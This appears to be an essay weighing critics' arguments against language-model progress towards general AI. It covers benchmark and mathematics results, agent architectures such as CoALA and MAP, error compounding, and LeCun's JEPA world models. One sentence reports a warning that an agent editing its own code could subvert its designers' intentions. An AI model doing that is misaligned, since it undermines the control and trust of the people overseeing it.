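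ARC Prize was sceptical until recently. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that models' reasoning was still tied to what their training data covered, and in December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. The strong claim that language models cannot work out rules they have never seen has since failed, but a weaker one survives. Companies can train on thousands of similar puzzles, so a model's training may cover the genre well even when each game is new. Byrnes makes this point about competition mathematics, where the problems are original but a limited number of techniques solves them.

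### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is a stronger test because nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that experts had solved without publishing the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that at least five of its model's attempts at these problems were probably correct.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed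 in the summer. One of the ten addressed a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for years as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that he felt the importance of several others "in my bones".

By October the output was too large for most specialists to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields by an unreleased OpenAI model. Some of the papers have computer-checked proofs.

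The models may be finding easy solutions that people overlooked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested to Scientific American that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expected models to find more "easy" solutions to such problems. That probably explains some of the results, but it doesn't fit the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very intensely only for brief moments. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, recounts that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that one of them and another colleague settled the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.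 A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, was ready the next day.

Another October result is even harder to explain as imitation. The exponential time hypothesis says that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang, 2026) reports that most specialists believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers assumed it. OpenAI's model proved it false. A system that only reproduced what experts write would have repeated that the hypothesis is probably true.

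The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled, the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Five days later, a team at Anthropic cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and it passed six checkers.

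Alpöge and Claude worked together. Alpöge suggested combining two lines of argument that had worked in a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogy. Claude then outpaced him and contributed much more than one would expect from a research tool.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argued that nobody had yet found the algorithm he expects to replace language models because some simple things are hard to discover, and he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. He expected language models to help find this algorithm about as much as other useful tools, such as programming libraries and search engines. After 2026, that estimate looks too low. If a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it could plausibly contribute a lot to finding a new learning algorithm too.

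### Learning from few examples

Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while AI systems need vastly more. Networks need more because each passage of text shifts their parameters only slightly, so a fact or skill usually has to appear many times in the training data before a network can use it reliably. Byrnes estimates that a language model's training data amounts to tens of thousands of human lifetimes.

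A trained model can learn much faster, because it can pick up a rule from examples in its input without changing its parameters. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The human standard is also higher than it may seem, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. People still handle a far wider range of situations, but the claim that language models can't learn a new task from little experience is no longer true in general.

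The claim holds up better for networks that start with no prior training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, from early 2026, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December, according to Faisal, another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69%. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, guided by some human-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

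There seems to be a lot of room for algorithms that learn from less data, but it is less clear whether general AI needs them. A company pays for pretraining once and can then run the same model millions of times, so inefficient training mostly costs money. It becomes an obstacle in areas where the data doesn't exist, such as trades whose practitioners rarely write anything down.

### Learning on the job

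The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that a lack of continual learning was the main limit on language models at work. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away after a mistake, and giving the next student written notes, which could never be good enough. In his view, people become valuable at work by building context and learning from small failures, but a model loses most of this when a session ends.

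Developers normally fix a model's parameters after training, so anything it learns later must fit into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. When the window fills up, the software has to discard or summarize some of that text.

Part of the apparent inability to learn came from poor software. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discards a model's reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and summarizing the older history tripled the model's score and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

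The agents in Frieder's contest system record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain after the context window has filled. The system learns during a game only through these files, because its parameters don't change. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Other contest teams adjust a network's parameters by briefly training it on the examples in the puzzles it is about to solve. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 used this technique. This is learning during use, but it falls far short of a model that grows steadily more expert over a year.

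Byrnes's objection concerns these longer periods. His example is the scheme, a concept that reshaped algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. He told Shapira that a language model might be able to invent such a concept, but he doubts it could then spend months building on it if all the new knowledge stayed in its context window. Shapira suggested having software keep notes and retrain the model every few days. Byrnes thinks that open-ended progress requires continually updating the parameters with good knowledge, and that language models can't do this.

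The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against Byrnes's view. The original version had 175,187 Lean files, with later files drawing on results proved in earlier ones, so Claude helped to build a very large body of new mathematics outside its parameters. But the work took only about six weeks, an expert guided it, and much of the material came from existing theory that Claude would have seen in training. Notes and files seem to be a workable substitute for continual learning over hours or weeks, though Byrnes could still be right about work that lasts years.

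### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's best-known complaint is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text contains that information. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly, so evidently they can infer enough about the physical world from what people write about it.

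LeCun's later argument is about the quantity of data. By 2024 the largest models had trained on roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. He estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. The comparison is rough, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical and a byte of text usually holds more new information. It still explains why competence in language might not carry over to movement.

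LeCun says the gap remains in robotics, and the evidence for that is better. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in April 2025 that its π0.5 system could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. The system grew out of a model trained on language and images, which supports the scaling side, but it needed a large amount of robot data and still made mistakes. By contrast, Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a person who tries an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, with no engineering project to prepare them.

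Results on ARC-AGI-3 don't close this gap. Astra builds a model of each game, but the games wait for its next move and give it their exact state. A robot has to act on blurred and partial information while things keep moving, and a mistake may break something. Its training is also slower, because it can repeat a task a million times overnight only in simulation. Critics were wrong that text teaches nothing about physical objects, but their claim that language models lack a person's ability to learn physical skills still stands.

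If general AI is defined by intellectual work, it might not need robotic skill. An AI could be an excellent lawyer without being able to load a dishwasher. Robotic skill matters more for laboratory science and engineering, and for whether AI could run the economy without people.

### Running long projects alone

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason to doubt that language models could handle long tasks. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model cannot correct the error later, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

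The formula is correct, but its assumptions are wrong for modern agents, which can notice and fix mistakes. Long projects are feasible when something reliable catches the errors. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, and nobody could correct any, the whole proof would have had about 1 chance in 24 million of being right. But Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so Claude could try again.

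Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% and put GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath but failed almost four out of five freelance projects, which shows how poorly success at puzzles and proofs predicts performance at ordinary work.

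That contrast supports part of Byrnes's argument. He told Shapira that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized training data and practice tasks, with a heavy emphasis on coding, and that people shouldn't generalize from the results. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on this kind of work. If a barrier exists, it must apply to projects that last for months and whose goals change along the way. Freelance projects usually take a professional hours or days, and the client has already decided what to ask for.

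Byrnes's billion-dollar company is a much harder test, and no AI has come close to passing it, so his prediction still stands. Paktechstan reported in December 2026 that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that every one lost money. Three days is too short to tell much about a business, but the result hardly suggests that agents are ready to run one alone. Almost no individual person meets Byrnes's standard either, so a language model could do nearly all of a skilled person's work, and count as general AI, without proving him wrong.

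### Claims that nobody can check

For some of the most popular criticisms, such as "it can't truly reason" and "it can't create knowledge", critics never specified what would count as evidence against them. "It can't do anything novel" is nearly as hard to test. Shapira says that when he asks people who hold such views to name something a person does in a typical year that AI can't, they suggest inventing general relativity, which almost no human could do either.

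Byrnes predicts that millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would not develop science and technology as humanity did. Nobody can run that experiment. He also guesses that if he spent a year designing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code could. A sceptic could run a smaller version of this test in a few months, and it would measure something very close to the ability he thinks language models lack.

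Critics are also accused of moving the goalposts whenever a model passes a test. ARC Prize can fairly reply that Lukas Donkers, who worked on the design of ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk while scores were still very low that solving it would not mean AGI had arrived. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027. Scoring will be difficult because an automatic grader needs some description of a good answer in advance, and that is hard to write for an idea nobody has had yet.

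## How do systems built around a language model add memory, planning and control?

Engineers can address some of the weaknesses critics point to, such as forgetting earlier work or acting without checking, with software outside the network. This software can store the model's findings, break its goals into smaller ones and review its plans. The idea of building a mind from such parts is older than language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

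### ACT-R and Soar

A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of memories and processes that designers can fill with knowledge for any task. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares two of the best known. ACT-R is mainly meant to model human behaviour and Soar to build general AI agents, but they share most of their structure.

Both have several separate memories. Working memory holds the current situation and the agent's goals, and declarative memory holds lasting facts and experiences. Procedural memory holds rules that specify what to do under given conditions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated such rules in 1972 with a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off.

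On each cycle, the architecture compares the rules with working memory, picks one action and carries it out. The action might change a goal, fetch a fact from declarative memory or move a limb. Working memory has then changed, so a different rule may match on the next cycle. In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a module for planning, because complex thought is supposed to arise from long sequences of these cycles.

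When Soar's rules don't settle what to do, it opens a "substate", where it treats choosing the next action as a separate problem and works on it with the same mechanisms. It can also add new rules to its procedural memory.

These systems became less popular among AI researchers over the past few decades. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. The systems work only where someone can describe the situation in logical terms, and people have to write many of the rules in advance.

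### Putting a language model at the centre

A language model avoids both problems. Sumers and colleagues treat it as an enormous set of probabilistic rules. A traditional rule might allow the text X to become X followed by Y, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible Y. The model accepts any text and nobody has to write its rules, but people can't read those rules.

Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for some 20 years, proposed a similar substitution in 2023, with the language model replacing the part of ACT-R that selects the next mental action. He compared a model on its own to a person who has excellent automatic language but cannot remember past events or direct their own thoughts, an ability psychologists call "executive function". He saw early versions of the missing parts in programs such as AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 split a goal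 into subgoals, act on one and judge whether it had succeeded.

Sumers and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework, CoALA, which keeps Soar's memories but changes what goes into them.

| Memory | In Soar | In a language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Current perceptions, goals and intermediate results | Data that software copies into the context window |
| Episodic | Records of the agent's past behaviour | Logs of earlier sessions |
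| Semantic | Facts about the world | Documents or a database |
| Procedural | If–then rules | The network's parameters and the agent's code |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes CoALA as a "design language" for analysing agents and spotting what they lack, more than a new system. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but finds that it has separate names for facts and memories of conversations without separate rules for updating them. The paper argues that a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of one conversation should usually fade.

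### One task, three cycles

Sumers and colleagues sketch a shop assistant that can search the shop's stock and a customer's past purchases. It can add to the customer's record but can't change the stock list or its own code. Suppose a customer asks it for waterproof walking boots that cost no more than $150, including delivery.

The software starts the first cycle by reading the goal from working memory. It then searches the customer's record, which shows that she takes a size 9 and returned a narrow pair last year. It puts the goal and these facts into a prompt and asks the model to propose actions. The model suggests either asking for her size or searching the stock. The software calls the model again to check both options, and the model rejects asking for her size because the record already gives it. The software runs the search and stores the five results in working memory.

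In the second cycle, the goal is the same, and the software retrieves descriptions of the five pairs. The model proposes the cheapest, at $110. This pair fails the check because its fit is narrow, so the software returns the objection to the model, which then proposes a wide pair at $140. This pair passes, so the software sends the recommendation and stores the customer's reply that she likes the boots but needs them by Friday.

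The third cycle begins with a search for delivery options. The model proposes express delivery for $15, but the check rejects it because the total of $155 is over the limit. The model then suggests free collection from a nearby branch on Thursday, and the customer accepts. Finally, the software saves a short summary to her record in a database, including her preference for wide boots. The network's parameters haven't changed, so this information will help only if a later search finds it.

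Some agents also store new skills. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, writes a short program for each new task, runs it and revises it until it works. It then saves the program in a library for later programs to use, so its program for fighting zombies can call the one for making a stone sword. Sumers and colleagues warn that storing skills is riskier than storing facts, because an agent that edits its own code can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

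### A planner with six modules

The shop assistant considers one action at a time, which isn't enough when an early move limits later ones. When planning a route, models of the time often moved between rooms that weren't connected, even though they could recognize the same move as impossible when asked about it separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), a more elaborate system than the shop assistant, to address this weakness.

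MAP's six modules can all be the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions and up to three examples each. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. The Actor proposes moves, and the Monitor rejects any that break the rules and explains why. For each remaining move, the Predictor predicts the resulting situation, and the Evaluator estimates how many more moves it would take to reach the goal from there. The software can repeat this to look several moves ahead before choosing one, and looking two moves ahead gave the best balance of performance and cost. The Orchestrator decides when the system has reached the subgoal.

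MAP solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems as GPT-4 alone and made no illegal moves. The puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, was reworded so that GPT-4 would be unlikely to recognize it. Without the Monitor, 31% of MAP's moves were illegal, while removing other parts led to no illegal moves. On PlanBench, a harder planning benchmark, MAP solved 24% of delivery problems and 27% of block-stacking problems with disguised names, compared with 17% and 11% for GPT-4 given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. MAP ran without look-ahead search on PlanBench because the search would have cost too much.

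In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should borrow templates from psychology and older AI instead of arranging parts by trial and error. They support this view with MAP, whose modules resemble functions that neuroscientists attribute to regions of the prefrontal cortex. Some would rather let AI systems design agents automatically. Liu and colleagues reply that these templates would still be good starting points, and that an automatic search might well rediscover them.

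Since one network did all six jobs, MAP's results suggest that GPT-4 already had most of the abilities it needed for these puzzles but failed to combine them. Later models are better at combining them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many designs for splitting up problems predate reasoning models, which can often split up problems themselves. MAP's lead over GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that MAP would help a model like Astra.

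### Do added abilities multiply each other's value?

Herd expected an agent's parts to achieve more together than separately. Memory makes the context window more useful by adding only what matters to the current goal, and executive function makes memory more useful by choosing what to search for. In his example, an agent fails to buy a hairbrush online and tries to identify the difficulty. If the website rejected the order, the agent should search its memory for orders from similar sites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush, it should search for times when the product had another name.

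Suppose a job requires an agent both to recall the right experience and to notice its own mistakes, and the agent succeeds at each half the time. If the two abilities are independent, it completes 25% of such jobs. Raising one ability to 90% increases that to 45%, a gain of 20 points. Raising the other to 90% as well increases it to 81%, a further gain of 36 points.

But some improvements make others less valuable. Sumers and colleagues point out that a longer context window could reduce the need for long-term memory, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has less need for a component that catches them. Herd's argument is strongest for jobs that need several abilities at once, none of which the model can supply by itself.

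He also thought progress would be quick because individuals and small companies could afford to test a new loop or memory, since doing so doesn't require training a network. In HuggingGPT, one of the systems he cited, ChatGPT called other AI models after seeing between one and 40 examples of the correct commands, though the calls often failed.

Herd cautioned that frequent calls to the best models are slow and expensive, and that some combinations might fail for deep reasons. He also thought continued development of large models might overtake the whole approach.

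### How the 2023 forecast turned out

The coding agents of 2026, with their loops, tools and notes, have the general structure that Herd described. Small teams, including some of those that built the ARC-AGI scaffolds, have also contributed, but the parts of these systems have developed unevenly.

Progress on memory was slower. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, from 2025, Herd wrote that agent development was facing more challenges than he had "initially feared". Developers could already add memory by having software summarize the current task, search stored text, or train the model further on new information. Herd concluded that the main obstacle was the agents' incompetence, since they couldn't yet decide for themselves what was worth remembering. *Real AGI*, a forum post that matches kinds of human memory to their equivalents in agents, describes searchable text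 memory as "poorly implemented".

The cruder method of keeping notes in text files caught on instead. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, is willing to consider the argument that AGI arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code's note-taking software rather than with any model. He still doesn't call Claude or Astra AGI, because neither updates its parameters as it works.

Planning and self-checking, by contrast, moved into the network. Herd wrote in 2023 that a language model couldn't stop to predict outcomes before deciding, so the surrounding software would have to make it do so. Reinforcement learning has since taught models to do much of this in their own reasoning. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future "GPT-N" that would list possible actions, simulate them and keep its whole memory in a very long context, but they thought this unlikely in the near term. Astra does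 something similar in the small games of ARC-AGI-3.

Herd was right about the loop, the tools and the notes, and larger models did take over much of the executive function, as he had cautioned they might. In 2025 he still considered language model agents the most likely route to AGI. I think that is a reasonable bet, but if the model keeps taking over the planning, an AGI of this kind would owe more to scaling than to its architecture.

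### A theoretical case for many specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that scaling a single model isn't enough, and that systems of cooperating specialists are "a foreseeable pathway to AGI".

Their argument begins with what they call the Average Trap. Suppose task *k* makes up a share αₖ of all work and would go best with parameters θₖ. A single network has to use one set of parameters, θ, for everything, and its extra loss is approximately

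½ Σ αₖ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ *H*ₖ (θ − θₖ)

where *H*ₖ measures how quickly performance on task *k* suffers as the parameters move away from their best values. Take a network with one parameter and two equally common tasks, whose best values are 0 and 2. If *H* is 1 for both, the best compromise is a value of 1, and the extra loss is 0.5.

The proof assumes that each task has its own best parameter setting and that these settings differ. That is plausible for a network with one parameter but not for one with a trillion, where different parameters can handle law and chemistry. The paper's next step also assumes a network large enough to fit all its training data, which would remove any tradeoff between tasks on that data.

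Specialists can need much less data than a single network because each one faces a simpler problem. If a learner has to cover a space with *D* dimensions, its error falls roughly as *N* to the power −1/*D*, where *N* is the number of examples. For a specialist whose problem has only *d* dimensions, the error falls as *N* to the power −1/*d*. With *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single network but only 32 times as much for the specialists.

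This comparison heavily favors the specialists because it assumes that each task is sent to the right specialist almost without error, and that the specialist can ignore every irrelevant dimension. The single network has neither advantage and has to learn about regions where no real task lies. Actual language models do much better than the comparison predicts for a single network. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss from limited text is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.28, which would correspond to about four dimensions here. The match is only approximate because the two formulas measure error differently, but a single network seems to avoid most of the predicted penalty.

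Liao and colleagues analyse what happens when the system picks the wrong specialist. They conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, because too few would be too general and too many would be hard to choose between. But as written, both terms in their formula grow with the number of specialists, so the trade-off appears only if adding specialists also makes each one's problem simpler.

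The analysis of agents that pass work to one another is more useful. In this analysis, the system's error is multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly each agent's mistakes affect the final result. This implies that designers should put checks after long chains of work and just before critical decisions.

The paper reports no experiments. It argues from three observations: no model leads every benchmark, scaling laws show diminishing returns, and mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, have been successful. But developers train a mixture of experts as one model, so its success fits the scaling view just as well. The paper also cites Claude Code and Codex as early examples of its approach. Its theory is about agents with separate parameters, though, and a coding agent can do all its reasoning with one network.

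Liao and colleagues disagree with people who think one scaled model will be enough. They argue that scaling works but brings ever smaller gains, and that few researchers are completely satisfied with any single model, even for coding. This suggests that scaling hasn't succeeded yet, but it doesn't show that it can't. They also accept that teams of agents often fail, and they blame badly designed connections. They may be right, but unless someone specifies a good design in advance, no failure could count against their theory. They also advise researchers who can't afford to train large models to work on agent systems, which is easier to defend.

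### Errors that compound

Every added part can introduce errors. LeCun's calculation about tokens also applies to calls between modules. Suppose a system makes six calls to a model per cycle and needs 20 cycles to finish a job, or 120 calls in all. If each call is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of success is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

Now add a checker that never rejects good work, catches some share of the mistakes and makes the system try again.

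| Length of job | No checker | Catches half of mistakes | Catches 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 calls | 30% | 55% | 89% |
| 1,200 calls | Under 0.001% | 0.2% | 30% |

The better checker lets the system work about ten times as long with the same odds of success, but it doesn't remove the limit. A more reliable model would do equally well. If each call were right 99.9% of the time, the system would finish the 120-call job 89% of the time without a checker. With both improvements, it would succeed 99% of the time. On this calculation, structure and scale both make the system more likely to finish a long job, and they work best together.

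A checker could realistically miss half the mistakes, because it is often the same model with different instructions. If the model misunderstood a request when it proposed an action, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks. Ordinary software that adds up a price isn't prone to the same errors, but it can check only what someone has specified. Checking was easy for MAP's Monitor because the rules of a puzzle specify which moves are legal.

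The calculation treats each mistake as a separate event, but a mistake saved in memory can keep causing errors. If the shop assistant wrongly records that a customer needs wide boots, every later session will start from that false fact, and the checker will reject boots that would have fitted her. An agent that works for months therefore needs a way to check and correct its own notes.

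## How would designs that replace the language model work?

In the agents described so far, a language model still does the reasoning. For most of that work, Yann LeCun would use a system that predicts the consequences of its own actions, and Steven Byrnes would use a learning algorithm like the brain's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would divide the work between neural networks and explicit rules. LeCun's design is the most detailed, and parts of it already control real robots.

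### LeCun's six modules

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their minds and use them to try out actions in advance (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) puts a model of this kind at the centre of a system with six modules. He calls the paper a position paper and says almost all of its ideas are old.

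| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will happen after each possible action |
| Cost | Gives every actual or predicted state a number for how bad it is |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and searches for the best one |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted states with their costs |
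| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task and chooses subgoals |

The cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ *TC*ⱼ(*s*)

The *IC* terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers write and training cannot change. In a robot, they might penalize damage, a low battery or a person's distress. The *TC* terms come from a critic, a network that learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, so it can focus the system on one subgoal at a time. LeCun wants the intrinsic costs fixed so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour, but this works only if the engineers wrote good ones.

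He also wants every module to be differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change in any module's output would change the final cost. Neural networks are differentiable, but rules that jump from true to false are not.

### Planning by looking for the lowest cost

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of coffee to a table, and a chair is in the way. The perception module estimates where everything is, and the actor proposes a few sequences of three actions. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the next state, and so on. The cost module then scores every predicted state. With invented numbers, the result might be:

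| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, fast | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Straight ahead, slowly | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Around the chair | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The fast plan looks best after one step because it brings the robot closest to the table, but the world model predicts that the robot will then hit the chair. Going around has the lowest total. Because the modules are differentiable, the actor can also improve a plan by calculating which small change to each action would reduce the total. This resembles training, except that it changes the actions rather than the networks' parameters. When small changes aren't informative, as in a choice between turning left and right, the actor can use ordinary search.

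The robot carries out only the first action or two before it looks again and makes a new plan, so errors in the later predictions do less harm. Engineers have controlled machines this way for decades and call it "model-predictive control". LeCun's design differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

Planning every movement like this would be slow, so the design includes a faster mode in which a network maps the perceived state directly to an action. The system trains this network to reproduce the actions it found through planning. A skill that once needed planning then becomes automatic, which frees the world model for other tasks.

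Long tasks need plans at several levels. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. It is easy to predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, but impossible to predict the path of the cook's hands several minutes ahead. LeCun therefore proposes stacking world models. The upper model would make rough predictions over long periods and turn its plan into subgoals. The lower model would work out the movements needed to reach them.

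### Why the world model predicts a summary

A language model can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary, but no network could do the same for every possible image. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images.

A network could instead predict a single picture of the next moment, but this works badly when more than one outcome is possible. Suppose a car is approaching a fork and is equally likely to go left or right. If training penalizes the squared error in each pixel, the best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, with a faint car on each road. The network also uses capacity on details such as moving leaves, which nobody can predict and which don't matter for driving.

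LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the system sees now, *x*, into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ. This summary is called an embedding. Another encoder does the same for what comes next, *y*, to produce *s*ᵧ. A predictor then tries to get from the first summary to the second, and its error is

*D*(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*))

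where *D* measures the distance between the two lists. The encoder can leave the leaves out of the summary. The extra variable *z* stands for whatever the present doesn't determine, such as which road the car will take, so different values of *z* give different predicted futures.

Models that generate pictures have improved a great deal since 2022. DeepMind's Dreamer 4, for instance, learned to simulate the video game Minecraft well enough to train an agent inside the simulation. Generating pictures is therefore another way to build a world model, but predicting summaries can take much less computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that one JEPA needed about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a system that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes under comparable conditions.

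### Stopping every summary from being the same

JEPA training can reach zero error without producing useful summaries. If both encoders output a list of zeros for every input, the predictor can always be right by predicting zeros. A robot relying on these summaries couldn't tell a cup from a chair. Researchers call this failure collapse.

One remedy is to train the network to give a high error to many mismatched pairs, such as a clip and the wrong continuation. LeCun rejects this because the number of mismatched examples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the summary. He prefers to require that the summaries carry information. VICReg, a method he helped develop, penalizes the network if any number in the summary hardly varies across a batch of examples. It also penalizes numbers that rise and fall together, since they repeat the same information.

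Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduced the whole training objective to two terms:

*L* = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(*Z*)

Here *z*ₜ₊₁ is the actual summary of the next video frame, and *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted one. SIGReg projects a batch of summaries, *Z*, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far they are from a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions. Identical summaries would form a single spike in every direction and get a large penalty. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that researchers need to tune, whereas the only earlier method that trained the encoder and predictor together from raw video had six.

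### V-JEPA 2 and its robot tests

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, is the largest test of these ideas described here. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the model in two stages. In the first, they hid patches of video clips and trained the model to predict summaries of the missing patches from the rest. They used an encoder with up to a billion parameters and more than a million hours of internet video. To prevent collapse, they took the target summaries from a copy of the encoder that changed more slowly than the original.

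The first stage taught the model how scenes change but not how to control a robot. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. This predictor also received the arms' movements, so it learned what each movement does.

The researchers then used the model to control robot arms in two labs where they had collected no training data. A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system tries out movements in its world model, picks those whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal picture, makes a movement and plans again. It could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else using a single camera, without training on those tasks. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts with new objects.

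These results support LeCun's claim that a machine can learn mostly by watching, since the model was trained on at least 16,000 times as much ordinary video as robot video. But the tasks were short, and when a task had several stages, people supplied the intermediate goals that the configurator is supposed to find. Sixteen seconds per action is also far too slow for most physical work. The delay comes from searching repeatedly through possible actions, which *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes as the drawback of V-JEPA 2's flexibility.

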